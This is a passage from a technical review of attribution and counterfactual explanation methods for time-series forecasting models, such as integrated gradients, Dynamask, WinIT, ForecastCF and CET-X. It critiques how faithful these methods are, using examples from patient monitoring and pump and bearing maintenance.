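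This comparison favors methods with a zero baseline, because the test also replaces readings with zero. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the readings with averages instead, TIMING's lead over ordinary integrated gradients was only 0.250 to 0.243. The result on an industrial boiler dataset is more convincing, with TIMING leading by 1.578 to 0.752 with zeros and by 1.259 to 0.759 with averages.

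Integrated gradients can also follow a path through frequencies instead of individual readings, as Kechris and colleagues did to explain their heart rate model. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extended a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to wavelets, which describe a signal as short bursts at particular frequencies. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the original signal. A bearing that knocks briefly on every turn might be easier to recognize as a series of bursts than as a list of important milliseconds. But unlike integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation has the weakness that it can produce different scores for two networks that always give the same outputs.

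### Masks: the fewest readings that preserve the forecast

A masking method searches for a small set of readings that is enough to reproduce the forecast. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask, which works as follows:

1. Give every reading $x$ a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, and replace the reading with $mx+(1-m)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average of neighbouring readings in the same channel. A value of 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it completely.
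2. Run the model on the altered window and measure how far the forecast moves.
3. Use the network's gradients to adjust the mask so that the forecast moves less. A penalty pushes a chosen share of the mask values, such as 10%, towards 1 and the rest towards 0. A second, optional penalty discourages jumps between neighbouring moments.
4. Repeat this with different shares, and keep the smallest one that reproduces the forecast within a set tolerance.

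Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on artificial data with three channels, exactly one of which mattered at any moment. A perfect explanation would mark a third of the readings. Dynamask marked 32%, while integrated gradients marked 87%. But the two methods ranked the readings almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91. Dynamask's main advantage here was a clear cut-off between important and unimportant readings, which makes a chart easier to read.

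Replacing readings with a local average avoids sudden jumps, but it can hide a model's reliance on slow changes. The ward patient's heart rate was 81 at 09:00, 85 at 10:00 and 89 at 11:00. Their average is 85, so replacing the 10:00 reading with it changes nothing. Because the replacement leaves a steady drift almost unchanged, the mask can discard the readings that make up the drift even if the model relies on it. Crabbé and van der Schaar also offer an average over current and past readings only, which would partly flatten the drift.

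Masks can also miss readings that matter. If a model raises an alarm when either of two thermometers reads high, and both do, keeping one is enough to preserve the alarm, so the other looks irrelevant. *TIMING* also reports that recent masking methods tend to give no importance to readings that counted against the prediction. A doctor would see which readings raised a patient's predicted risk, but not which ones lowered it.

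Later methods change how the gaps are filled or what the mask covers. Extrmask, from 2023, trains a network to produce the replacement values. XACT, from Frehr and colleagues, converts the signal into frequencies over time, masks those, and converts the result back for the model. On artificial telephone keypad tones, each made of two frequencies hidden among distracting ones, 97% of XACT's top two choices were correct, compared with 93% for FreqRISE, an earlier method that tries thousands of random masks. On real recordings of sleep and speech, no method was best on every measure.

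The sleep recordings also showed a problem with judging explanations by how well the selected parts preserve a prediction. When the model was given only the parts that FreqRISE ranked highest, it assigned the correct sleep stage an average probability of 95%, although its accuracy is only 80%. The selected parts evidently made the model favour the correct stage, but this does not show how it reached its original prediction.

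### How much a new reading shifted the prediction

Many monitoring models update their forecast whenever new readings arrive. When a patient's risk suddenly jumps, a nurse may want to know which of the latest readings caused the jump. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed a method called FIT for this question. To score a new heart rate reading, it takes these steps:

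1. Train a generator, a separate model that produces plausible next readings from past ones.
2. Calculate the risk before and after the latest readings arrived.
3. Keep the new heart rate, and have the generator fill in the other new readings with values that would plausibly go with it. Average the model's output over several such fillings.
4. Compare how far the old risk and this partly informed risk are from the current one.

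The score is

$$I=D(p_{\text{now}}\,\|\,p_{\text{before}})-D(p_{\text{now}}\,\|\,p_{\text{partial}})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability forecasts differ. Suppose the risk rose from 20% to 60%, which is a divergence of 0.38. With only the new heart rate known, the risk would be 50%, leaving a divergence of 0.02, so heart rate scores 0.36. With only the new blood pressure known, it would be 25%, leaving 0.27, so blood pressure scores 0.11. A score can be negative if a reading on its own moves the risk further from its current value.

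On artificial data in which the important channel changed over time, FIT's AUROC for finding the important readings was 0.80, and no other method exceeded 0.57. However, FIT measures only a reading's immediate effects. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) tested FIT on data in which a spike in one channel changed the correct answer. FIT's ranking scored 0.80 (1 is perfect) when the answer changed at once and 0.002 when it changed two steps later.

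Their own method, WinIT, also measures a reading's effect on later predictions. Suppose a pump's vibration spikes at 10:00 and the model raises an alarm at 10:02. WinIT uses a generator to replace all the vibration readings from 10:00 to 10:02, and the risk at 10:02 falls by, say, 50 percentage points. It then replaces only those from 10:01 to 10:02, and the risk falls by 5. WinIT attributes the difference, 45 points, to the 10:00 reading. Replacing that reading alone might have changed the risk little, because the readings after it could carry the same information. WinIT repeats the calculation for each prediction in the following window, usually ten steps, and averages the results. It scored 0.996 on the delayed spikes.

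Results from real patient data conflict. Leung and colleagues removed the top-scoring 5% of readings from MIMIC-III and measured how much worse the model predicted death. Removing the readings ranked highest by WinIT worsened the predictions almost five times as much as removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients. But in the test of 50 readings described above, also on MIMIC-III, integrated gradients scored 17 times as high as WinIT.

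The two tests remove readings differently. In Leung and colleagues' main test, removing a reading also removes every later reading in that channel, which gives an advantage to methods that pick early readings. Leung and colleagues also tried fairer rules, and WinIT still led. The test in *TIMING* removes a reading but leaves its neighbours in place. WinIT gives most credit to the moment when a channel changed, and replacing that reading has little effect on the forecast if the next ones show the same change. WinIT therefore seems better suited to finding when trouble started, and integrated gradients to finding which readings in the window the forecast depends on.

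### Local models

Another approach imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case being explained. LIME, published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, creates many altered versions of an input and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. KernelSHAP differs mainly in how it weights the altered versions.

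LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes than to contributions. Near the point (2, 3), the function $x_1x_2$ is approximately $3x_1+2x_2-6$, so LIME would give the inputs coefficients of about 3 and 2, while integrated gradients gave them 3 each. The saturated pump alarm is a problem for LIME too. The fitted line is almost flat if the altered inputs all have vibration close to 10 mm/s, but it slopes upwards if they extend down to 1 mm/s. The explanation therefore depends on how wide an area counts as "near", a setting users rarely see.

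For time series, the altered versions also have to look realistic. TS-MULE, a version of LIME for forecasts, alters whole segments of the window. Kreuzer and colleagues found that its results varied greatly between runs because its alterations are random. To keep the shape of the altered versions realistic, Li and colleagues rearrange blocks of the series and slightly change the strength of its cycles. They measure how close each altered version is to the original using the model's internal representation of the input instead of the raw readings. But adding local linear models to their own method, NVExplain, made its explanations less faithful on all four datasets they tried.

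### A separate explanation for each horizon

The 24 values in an hourly forecast of the next day can depend on different readings. For example, the value for the next hour may depend on the latest reading, and the value for tomorrow morning may depend on this morning's reading.

Integrated gradients and masks can explain a forecast one hour at a time, but explaining 24 hours this way takes 24 times as much computation. Methods that alter the input and measure how the forecast changes are more efficient, because one run of the model shows the effect on every hour.

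*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) replaces all the readings at one moment and records how much each hour of the forecast changes, then does the same for each reading separately. It multiplies the two changes to score the reading. For an electricity forecast one hour ahead, the latest hour and the same hour on the previous day scored highest.

Islam and Fox compared eleven methods on five recent models, using electricity, traffic and MIMIC-III data. On average, WinTSR came first on each dataset, feature ablation second and Dynamask last. Feature ablation is a simple method that replaces one reading at a time. The test replaces the top-scoring readings and measures the change in the model's output. WinTSR and feature ablation calculate their scores in a similar way, so the test's design partly explains their success. Still, a user with limited time could reasonably try feature ablation first.

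**PAX-TS**, from Kreuzer and colleagues, lets the user choose which feature of the forecast to explain, such as its maximum. It raises and lowers a past reading by 1%, 5% and 10%, and alters up to two neighbours on each side by smaller amounts to keep the curve smooth. For each version, it calculates

$$r=\frac{\pi(\hat y')-\pi(\hat y)}{\Delta}$$

where $\pi$ is the chosen feature of the forecast, $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the forecasts before and after the alteration, and $\Delta$ is the size of the alteration. The score is the average of the six results, with the sign reversed for the three downward changes.

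Scoring a 20-step window of one channel takes 120 runs of the model, plus one for the original forecast. Trying every subset of the 20 steps would take more than a million runs.

Kreuzer and colleagues applied PAX-TS to seven forecasting methods and ten datasets. They plotted the influence of each past step on each future step in a grid and grouped the grids by pattern. For monthly rainfall, the most accurate model's grid had diagonal stripes 12 months apart, so each forecast month depended on the same month a year earlier. A much less accurate model relied almost entirely on the latest month. Across all datasets, models with clear diagonals averaged 42% of a naive forecast's error, compared with 96% for models that relied on the last step.

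These patterns could help a developer notice that a model has missed a yearly cycle. But they don't show that the scores are faithful, and Kreuzer and colleagues didn't test this. Strongly seasonal data would also produce both diagonals and low errors, whichever model was used. Because PAX-TS makes small changes to the input, it measures something close to a slope, so lowering the saturated pump's vibration by 10%, to 9 mm/s, reduces the risk by only 0.16 points. Percentage changes also have no effect on a reading of zero, such as the flow through a closed valve.

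**NVExplain** produces a grid of lags by horizons, in which each column shows how important each past moment is to one future moment. Li and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. Slide the input window along the series, and record the model's internal representation at each position.
2. Measure how far the representation moves from each position to the next.
3. For each horizon, add up these movements, giving less weight to older ones. The weights fade more slowly for distant horizons.
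4. Convert the totals into shares that add up to 100% for each horizon.

They tested it on MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model, with 128 lags and 72 horizons. A horizon passed if replacing its most important lags with average values changed the forecast noticeably, and clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked lags did. The table shows the percentage of horizons that passed:

| Dataset | Random scores | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain | NVExplain with local models |
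|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 13.9 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 | 72.1 |

NVExplain was also fast. On the weather data, it took 15 seconds, compared with 133 for TimeSHAP and 259 for integrated gradients.

However, the differences between horizons come only from the fading weights, which Li and colleagues chose in advance, because the movements in step 2 are the same for every horizon. Even if a model's forecast for tomorrow relied mainly on the latest reading, the grid would still spread importance further back for tomorrow than for the next hour. The pass rates don't resolve this, since recent readings matter in most series and the comparison didn't include a method that always picks the latest ones. The published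 formula is also inconsistent with the published weather grid. The formula adds up movements from the newest back to each lag, so older lags can never score lower than newer ones, yet recent lags dominate the grid.

### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends first on the user's access to the model. A hospital that buys a deterioration alert may see only its outputs, which rules out gradients and most learned masks.

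| Method | Access needed | Cost per explanation | Baseline or replacement values | Random? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Network's slopes | One backward pass | None | No | What would a tiny change in this reading do? |
| Integrated gradients | Network's slopes | 20–300 gradient calculations | Fixed baseline | No | How much of the difference from the baseline comes from this reading? |
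| TIMING | Network's slopes | About 0.04 s in tests | Zero, with some stretches kept | Yes | The same, when parts of the window keep their true values |
| Dynamask | Network's slopes | A new search for every forecast | Local averages | Depends on the starting mask | Which few readings are enough to preserve the forecast? |
| FIT | Outputs, plus a trained generator | Several runs per channel and time step | Generated values | Yes | Which new reading explains the latest shift in risk? |
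| WinIT | Outputs, plus a trained generator | Grows with the number of later predictions | Generated values | Yes | When did a channel change in a way that affected later predictions? |
| LIME | Outputs only | Many runs and a regression | Altered inputs | Yes | What simple formula imitates the model near this case? |
| Sampled SHAP | Outputs only | Many runs | Baseline or background data | Yes | What does this reading contribute on average, over all orders? |
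| PAX-TS | Outputs only | Six runs per reading | None | No | How would a chosen feature of the forecast respond to a small change? |
| NVExplain (without local models) | Internal representation | 2–15 s in tests | None | No | When did the model's internal representation change most? |

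## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes slightly different readings for which the model would have given a more favorable forecast, whereas an attribution divides the forecast among the readings that produced it. For the pump that vibrates at 10 mm/s and has a 99.9% risk of failure, one counterfactual is that the risk would have been 50% at 3 mm/s. The gradient at 10 mm/s doesn't show this drop because it is nearly flat.

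A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the model's prediction. For example, it might state that the model would not predict a pump failure if the vibration were 3 mm/s. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), counterfactuals are always true of the model because they come from its actual predictions. An engineer can check this example by entering 3 mm/s into the model. However, it describes only one alternative input, and it doesn't show whether anyone could reduce the vibration to 3 mm/s or what would happen to the pump if they did.

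### The smallest change that works

Many different changes would improve a forecast, so the software looks for the smallest. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, set out the problem for yes-or-no decisions such as loans. For a forecasting model $f$, a window $x$ and a wanted range $R$, it becomes

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{dist}(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\in R,\quad x'\in P$$

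where $x'$ is the altered window and $P$ is the set of plausible windows. In practice, the software often turns these conditions into penalties and minimizes their sum:

$$L\bigl(f(x'),R\bigr)+\lambda_1\lVert x'-x\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert x'-x\rVert_0-\lambda_3\log p(x')$$

- $L$ measures how far the forecast is outside the wanted range.
- The second term is closeness, the total size of the changes.
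- The third is sparsity, the number of readings that change.
- The last is plausibility, where $p(x')$ is how likely such a window is, judging by past data.

The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ determine how much each term matters.

Suppose a pump's vibration $v$ and temperature $t$ are both two standard deviations above average, and the model calculates the risk as $10+20v+10t$ percent, which is 70%. The engineer wants to know what would have brought it down to 45%:

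| Change (in standard deviations) | Straight-line distance | Sum of changes | Readings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration −1, temperature −0.5 | 1.12 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Vibration −1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Temperature −2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The first change is the closest by straight-line distance, but the second is simpler and does better on the other two measures. The second could still be too implausible to use. If this pump's vibration and temperature always rise and fall together, the training data may contain no pump that is very hot but vibrates only moderately.

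*Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) favors smooth alterations to avoid sudden jumps in the altered series, on the assumption that normal series are smoother than abnormal ones. That assumption seems reasonable for body temperature, but less so for a valve that normally snaps open and shut.

A search for the smallest change tends to stop at the very edge of the wanted range. All three changes in the table give a risk of exactly 45%, so a slight upward fluctuation in either sensor would push the risk back over the limit. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, tested this sensitivity to noise in four methods that explain classifications. They added random noise to counterfactuals that had worked on a dataset of heart recordings. For two of the methods,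 fewer than 40% still worked when the noise was 0.4 times the signal's standard deviation. The classifier still got more than 65% of the original recordings right with three times as much noise. A method that substitutes a real recording from the other class was more robust to noise, but it changed far more of the input.

### Three methods for forecasts

**ForecastCF**, an early method from Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, lets the user set a lower and upper bound for every future step. For example, a clinician could ask for a blood pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg throughout the next eight hours. The search works as follows:

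1. Start with the real window and run the model.
2. Ignore the future steps that are already within bounds, and measure how far the others are from the bounds.
3. Use the network's gradients to adjust the past readings so that these distances shrink.
4. Repeat until every step is within bounds, or for at most 100 rounds.

The objective has no term for closeness or plausibility, so the altered window resembles the real one only because the search starts from the real window and stops early.

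Wang, Miliou and colleagues tested ForecastCF with four neural networks and six datasets. One dataset contained blood pressure readings from 1,035 heart patients in MIMIC-III, and the networks used 24 hours of readings to forecast the next 8. Depending on the network, ForecastCF brought 89–94% of the forecast hours within bounds. Substituting a past window that had led to a suitable outcome brought 48–67% within bounds, and scaling the whole window up or down brought 38–55%. ForecastCF also left 62–85% of the readings practically unchanged.

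However, the method handles only one channel, so it can improve a blood pressure forecast only by altering the patient's past blood pressure. A clinician would learn that the forecast would look better if last night's pressure had been higher, but could not act on that because the pressure is already in the past.

**CET-X**, from Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, alters outside variables that influence the forecast quantity, such as advertising in a forecast of sales. It minimizes

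$$\sum_t w_t(\bar x_t-\hat x_t)^2+\lambda\,d(\tilde Z,Z)$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the wanted value at time $t$, $\hat x_t$ is the model's prediction, and $w_t$ is the importance of that moment. $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ are the actual and altered outside variables, and $d$ is the distance between them. Users can restrict the search to variables they control, such as advertising but not the weather. The model predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as an input to the next, so an early change can have lasting effects.

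Kinjo first used artificial data with two outside variables, one of which had 2.5 times as much effect as the other. On average, the counterfactuals changed the stronger variable's latest value 2.4 times as much as the weaker one's, so the search changed the variables roughly in proportion to their effects. Raising $\lambda$ produced smaller changes but left the predictions further from the target.

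The real data were 61 months of Google searches in Japan. The model predicted searches for sake from earlier searches for sake, Japanese cuisine and hot pot, and CET-X found changes to the Japanese cuisine and hot pot searches that brought the predictions up to the target. Kinjo suggests this is evidence that making hot pot more available would immediately boost sake sales. The data don't support this, because searches for sake and hot pot follow the same seasons, and cold weather could be driving both.

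CET-X also alters past values. Kinjo explains that it could be extended to the future, but the outside variables have no actual future values to measure closeness against. The user would need to substitute recent or forecast values.

**A genetic algorithm** from Zuin and Veloso (2026), in *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, does search for future changes. They worked with a Brazilian food company whose vacuum system controls odors. If the pressure rises too far, the vacuum breaks and the odors contaminate the food. Sensors record 33 variables every 3 seconds, and a model made of decision trees forecasts the pressure 30 seconds ahead. Trees have no useful gradients, so the search imitates natural selection:

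1. For each variable, train models that forecast a range of plausible next values. For one variable, the range 15 seconds ahead was 1.84 to 1.98.
2. Describe a possible future by where each variable falls within its range at each step. With 33 variables and ten steps, this takes about 330 numbers.
3. Create 200 such futures. Score each on how close the pressure comes to the target, how similar the readings are to the present ones, and how likely the path is.
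4. Combine and randomly alter the best futures, and repeat for up to 100 generations.

In 28 of 30 runs, the search found a future that met the constraints. In one example, the pressure was heading for a vacuum break and the target was 5.0 Pa. The search found a future with a forecast of 5.87 Pa, within the accepted range of 4 to 6. The 0.13 Pa margin is much smaller than the model's average error 30 seconds ahead, which was 0.89 (presumably also in pascals).

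Zuin and Veloso give this future a likelihood of 42.9%. They calculate the figure from how far each value is from the middle of its forecast range, so it isn't the chance that the plant will recover. The company's experts used the tool to develop new countermeasures, but the experiments measured only whether the forecast came into range. The actual pressure may still stay out of range.

### Changing a reading and changing the patient

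Consider a patient with pneumonia whose oxygen saturation is 91%, and a model that forecasts deterioration from saturation alone. Suppose that 70% of the patients in its training data with a saturation of 91% had severe pneumonia, compared with 10% of those at 94%. Also suppose that 40% of patients with severe pneumonia deteriorated, and 5% of the others. The model's forecasts are then

$$\text{at 91\%:}\quad 0.7\times40\%+0.3\times5\%=29.5\%$$

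$$\text{at 94\%:}\quad 0.1\times40\%+0.9\times5\%=8.5\%$$

The counterfactual explanation, which is true of the model, is that the forecast risk would have been 8.5% if the patient's oxygen saturation had been 94%. Suppose a nurse gives the patient oxygen through a mask. The saturation rises to 94% and the forecast drops to 8.5%, but the oxygen hasn't cured the pneumonia. Patients like this one are still 70% likely to have a severe case, so the real risk is still about 29.5%, or perhaps a little lower because oxygen protects the organs while the lungs recover. The alert could therefore switch off while the patient is almost as ill as before.

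In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates $P(\text{deterioration}\mid S=94\%)$, the risk among patients observed to have a saturation $S$ of 94%. The nurse needs $P(\text{deterioration}\mid do(S=94\%))$, the risk when someone raises the saturation to 94%. The two differ because pneumonia affects both the saturation and the outcome.

The NEWS2 score partly avoids this problem. A saturation of 91% scores three points and 94% scores one, but receiving oxygen adds two, so the total stays the same when oxygen raises a patient's saturation from 91% to 94%. A counterfactual that changed the saturation but not the oxygen entry would wrongly show a two-point drop.

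A counterfactual explanation shows how a different sensor reading would change the forecast, but producing that reading may not change when the machine fails. Suppose a worn bearing heats its housing to 85 °C, and the model forecasts 12 days of remaining useful life. At 70 °C, it would forecast 30 days. An engineer could reach 70 °C by cooling the housing with water or by reducing the load. Cooling removes the heat after friction has produced it, so the bearing stays worn and will probably still fail in about 12 days. Reducing the load lowers the friction itself. If temperature is the model's only input, it forecasts 30 days in both cases, and a planner who trusts it may postpone the repair.

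König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, used simulations to measure how often counterfactuals change a model's prediction without changing the real outcome. In one simulation, a model screened hospital visitors for Covid using causes of infection, such as vaccination status, and symptoms, such as fever. Ordinary counterfactuals changed the model's decision in 100% of cases and the visitor's actual infection status in 0%, because changing symptoms took the least effort. The researchers' own method considers only causes of the outcome and requires a minimum probability of real improvement. At its strictest setting, 95% of visitors improved, with about three times the effort. But König and colleagues wrote the simulation, so they could give their method the correct causal model. They acknowledge that such models are rarely available in practice.

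Acting on a misleading counterfactual can also make the model less accurate. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that this happens when people change their inputs without changing the underlying facts, and that retraining then makes the advice useless. If a plant cooled all its worn bearings, its records would soon include many cool bearings that failed. A model retrained on those records would give less weight to temperature, which used to be a helpful warning sign.

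### What a guide to action needs

A counterfactual can guide action only if someone can change the inputs it alters. An operator can set a pump's speed, but as Chukwu and colleagues point out, patients can't change their ECG. Karazian and colleagues' SurvCF(t) allows changes only to what an operator controls, and CET-X offers this restriction as an option. The changes also need to be in the future, so ForecastCF's altered windows, which cover the past, can't be used as instructions.

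The altered readings must also form a trajectory that could occur. Someone with diabetes who eats less carbohydrate at noon will have lower glucose for some time afterwards, so editing each glucose reading separately can produce a series that the patient could not achieve. Chukwu and colleagues therefore recommend changing the input at one moment, modelling its effect on the rest of the series, and then running the forecast again.

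Changing one sensor channel can change others, so working out the effects of a change requires a causal model. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank. The lender requires salary plus five times savings to reach \$225,000. An ordinary counterfactual would raise the salary to \$100,000 and leave savings unchanged. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to \$85,000 also adds \$3,000 to savings, which is enough to qualify for the loan. In the same way, an explanation might list lower vibration, current and temperature as three separate changes when slowing the pump would achieve all of them.

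The genetic algorithm relies on Granger tests, which check whether one variable's past values improve forecasts of another. Unlike a causal model, these tests can't establish whether changing the first variable would change the second. If a worn bearing heats up before it vibrates, its temperature will help forecast the vibration, but cooling the bearing won't stop it vibrating.

| Method | Inputs someone can change | Possible trajectories | Causal model |
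|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastCF | No, only past readings of the forecast quantity | Not required | No |
| CET-X | Optional, but the changes are in the past | Only limits the size of changes | No |
| Zuin and Veloso | Some, which experts pick out afterwards | Keeps each variable within its forecast range | No, only Granger tests |
| Karimi and colleagues | Yes | Not designed for time series | Yes, but the user must supply it |
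| König and colleagues | Yes, and only causes of the real outcome | Not designed for time series | Yes, but the user must supply it |

Even a model that receives a controllable input, such as an insulin dose, may not have learned what that input does. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested this using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. They simulated the same virtual patients with the same history and meals but different insulin plans. They then compared the simulated difference in glucose with the difference that each model forecast:

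$$\Delta^{\text{true}}=g^{\text{altered}}-g^{\text{original}},\qquad \Delta^{\text{pred}}=\hat g^{\text{altered}}-\hat g^{\text{original}}$$

Models that seemed to forecast real patients' glucose well often got the size of insulin's effect wrong, or even its direction, which led to poor dose choices. A counterfactual search on such a model could recommend less insulin for a patient who needs more. Where a plant has a reliable simulator of its pumps, engineers could use it to check the model's predicted effects of changing speed and load before acting on a counterfactual.

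## Does the explanation describe the model?

Attributions are harder to check than counterfactuals because a claim such as "vibration contributed 35 points" doesn't correspond to any single model output. An attribution is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) classifies faithfulness as a "machine-side" measure because testing it requires only the explanation and the model, whereas "human-side" measures depend on people's judgments.

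People often judge explanations by their plausibility, which is how reasonable they seem to an expert. Suppose nurses take more frequent readings from patients who worry them, and a model learns to forecast deterioration from the number of readings. A faithful explanation would highlight that number, but a doctor would learn nothing new from it. An explanation that highlighted falling blood pressure would seem more sensible, but the doctor would wrongly believe that the model had detected a change in the patient's circulation.

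### Removing the highest-scored readings

Most of the comparisons in the earlier sections used the same basic test. Researchers replace the readings that the explanation ranks as most important and measure how much the forecast changes. If the explanation is faithful, the forecast should change more than when they replace readings at random. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, cites 75 works on tests of this kind. The tests differ in how many readings are replaced at a time, in what order, and in how the effect is measured, so their results are often not comparable.

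Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted the test to forecasts with two scores. The first is the average change in the forecast $f$ as the top readings disappear one by one:

$$\text{AOPCR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(X)-f(X_{\setminus 1:k})\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is the window, and $X_{\setminus 1:k}$ is the same window with random values from the data in place of the $k$ highest-scored readings. If a forecast of 50 falls to 44, 40 and 39 as the top three readings are replaced one by one, the changes are 6, 10 and 11, and the score is their average, 9. The second score is the percentage of readings that researchers have to remove before the forecast moves by 10%. A lower percentage is better.

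Ozyegen and colleagues used two scores to compare SHAP with omission, which replaces one reading at a time with its average. SHAP did best overall, but the scores sometimes ranked the methods differently. For a neural network forecasting electricity use, SHAP led on the first score, by 0.114 to 0.086, but omission was slightly better on the second, needing 13.0% of the readings compared with 14.1% for SHAP. The first score covered only the top ten readings in a window of about 1,000, so a method can do well on it and still rank the next hundred badly.

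A more basic flaw in the test, shared by many SHAP calculations, is that the edited window may be physically impossible. Suppose a pump's valve is open, its flow is normal, and strong vibration has raised the failure risk to 50%. Replacing the vibration with its average lowers the risk to 20%. Replacing the flow with zero instead produces a window in which the pump is running and the valve is open, but nothing flows. If the training data contain nothing like this, the model could output any risk, such as 95%. Replacing flow would then change the forecast by 45 points and replacing vibration by only 30, so an explanation that wrongly ranked flow first would get the better score.

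Using the average flow instead of zero creates the same problem whenever the valve is closed. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that the absence of a feature has no clear definition in a time series, whereas image researchers can at least use black pixels.

One remedy is to remove the readings from the training data as well and retrain the model, so that the edited inputs are no longer unfamiliar. However, the retrained model may work differently from the original. If thermometer B duplicates thermometer A and developers delete A's readings, the new model can use B and forecast just as well. This makes A look unimportant even though the original model relied on it.

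### A benchmark with known answers

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) avoided impossible inputs by generating the data themselves. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. They filled the cells with one of seven types of background signal, such as random noise or a noisy wave. They then added 1 to certain cells in one class of series and subtracted 1 in the other, and trained neural networks to tell the classes apart.

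With ten layouts of informative cells, this made 70 datasets. In one layout, the informative cells formed a box in the middle of the series. In others, the box moved, or the signal appeared in only a few channels or at only a few moments. In some layouts, the class depended on where the signal was instead of whether it was positive or negative.

The benchmark covered four types of network:

- an LSTM, which processes a series step by step and keeps a memory
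- an LSTM that can also refer back to earlier inputs
- a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis
- a Transformer

Ismail and colleagues explained each network with ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, several versions of SHAP and methods that replace readings. They also included random scores for comparison. They replaced high-scoring cells with fresh values from the same background process, so the edited series still resembled the training data.

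One study measured precision, the share of highlighted cells that were informative, and recall, the share of informative cells that were highlighted. Both measures gave more weight to cells with higher scores. Although the networks classified more than 95% of series correctly, most combinations of network and method failed to find the informative cells. The explanations usually identified the right moments but highlighted almost every channel, so an engineer could learn when a problem began but not which sensors were responsible.

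The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. For the ordinary LSTM, removing the highlighted cells did not clearly reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. The removal test was also a poor measure of whether a method had highlighted the right cells, because in most cases the methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall.

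To find the cause, Ismail and colleagues gave the same series to an image network as pictures, and the network's explanations picked out the right cells. When they rearranged each series into a single channel, the temporal convolutional network's explanations were also readable, but with two or more channels they became hard to read. The researchers concluded that the methods fail when time and channel are both present and the scores mix them up. They did not establish the mathematical reason.

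Low recall doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because a network may not need every informative cell. In the larger boxes, more than 35% of cells carried the signal, so a network could reach high accuracy using only a fraction of them. Low precision is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. Ismail and colleagues generated each channel independently, so an uninformative channel couldn't help a network the way an outdoor thermometer can help a pump model.

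### Scoring the moment before the channel

Since existing methods found the right moments, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring moments and channels separately. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Explain the original series.
2. Mask all channels at one moment, explain the series again, and add up how much all the scores changed. This is the moment's score. Repeat for every moment.
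3. At each moment whose score passes a threshold, mask one channel at a time and measure the change in the same way. This is the channel's score.
4. Multiply the two scores.

Suppose 10:14 scores 0.9, and at that moment vibration scores 0.8 and temperature 0.1. Multiplying each by 0.9 gives final scores of 0.72 for vibration and 0.09 for temperature. At an unimportant moment, both final scores would be zero.

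Rescaling raised the gradient method's score on a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 for a fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. The rescaled method beat the others in that comparison but was still far from a perfect score of 1. Rescaling is also slow. If ten of the 50 moments pass the threshold, one explanation requires 551 runs of the underlying method instead of one.

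WinTSR, Islam and Fox's windowed successor to the original procedure, measures changes in the forecast instead of changes in another method's scores, so it is much faster and doesn't need a second method. The original procedure took so long that Islam and Fox didn't finish testing it on one of their five models.

The shortcut can hide readings whose effects cancel out. Suppose that at 10:14 the vibration reading raises the forecast by 10 points and the temperature reading lowers it by 10. Masking both leaves the forecast unchanged, so the moment scores zero. Multiplying by that score then gives both readings a score of zero, although each had a large effect.

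WinTSR's good results, described earlier, come from removal tests on real data, where nobody knows the correct explanation. WinTSR may have solved the problem of highlighting every channel, but these tests can't show whether it has.

### When the signal is a rhythm or a trend

A bearing with a chipped track knocks every time a ball rolls over the chip, perhaps 100 times a second at a steady speed. The rate of the knocks identifies the fault, so a model can diagnose it correctly from a one-second window in which no particular moment is important.

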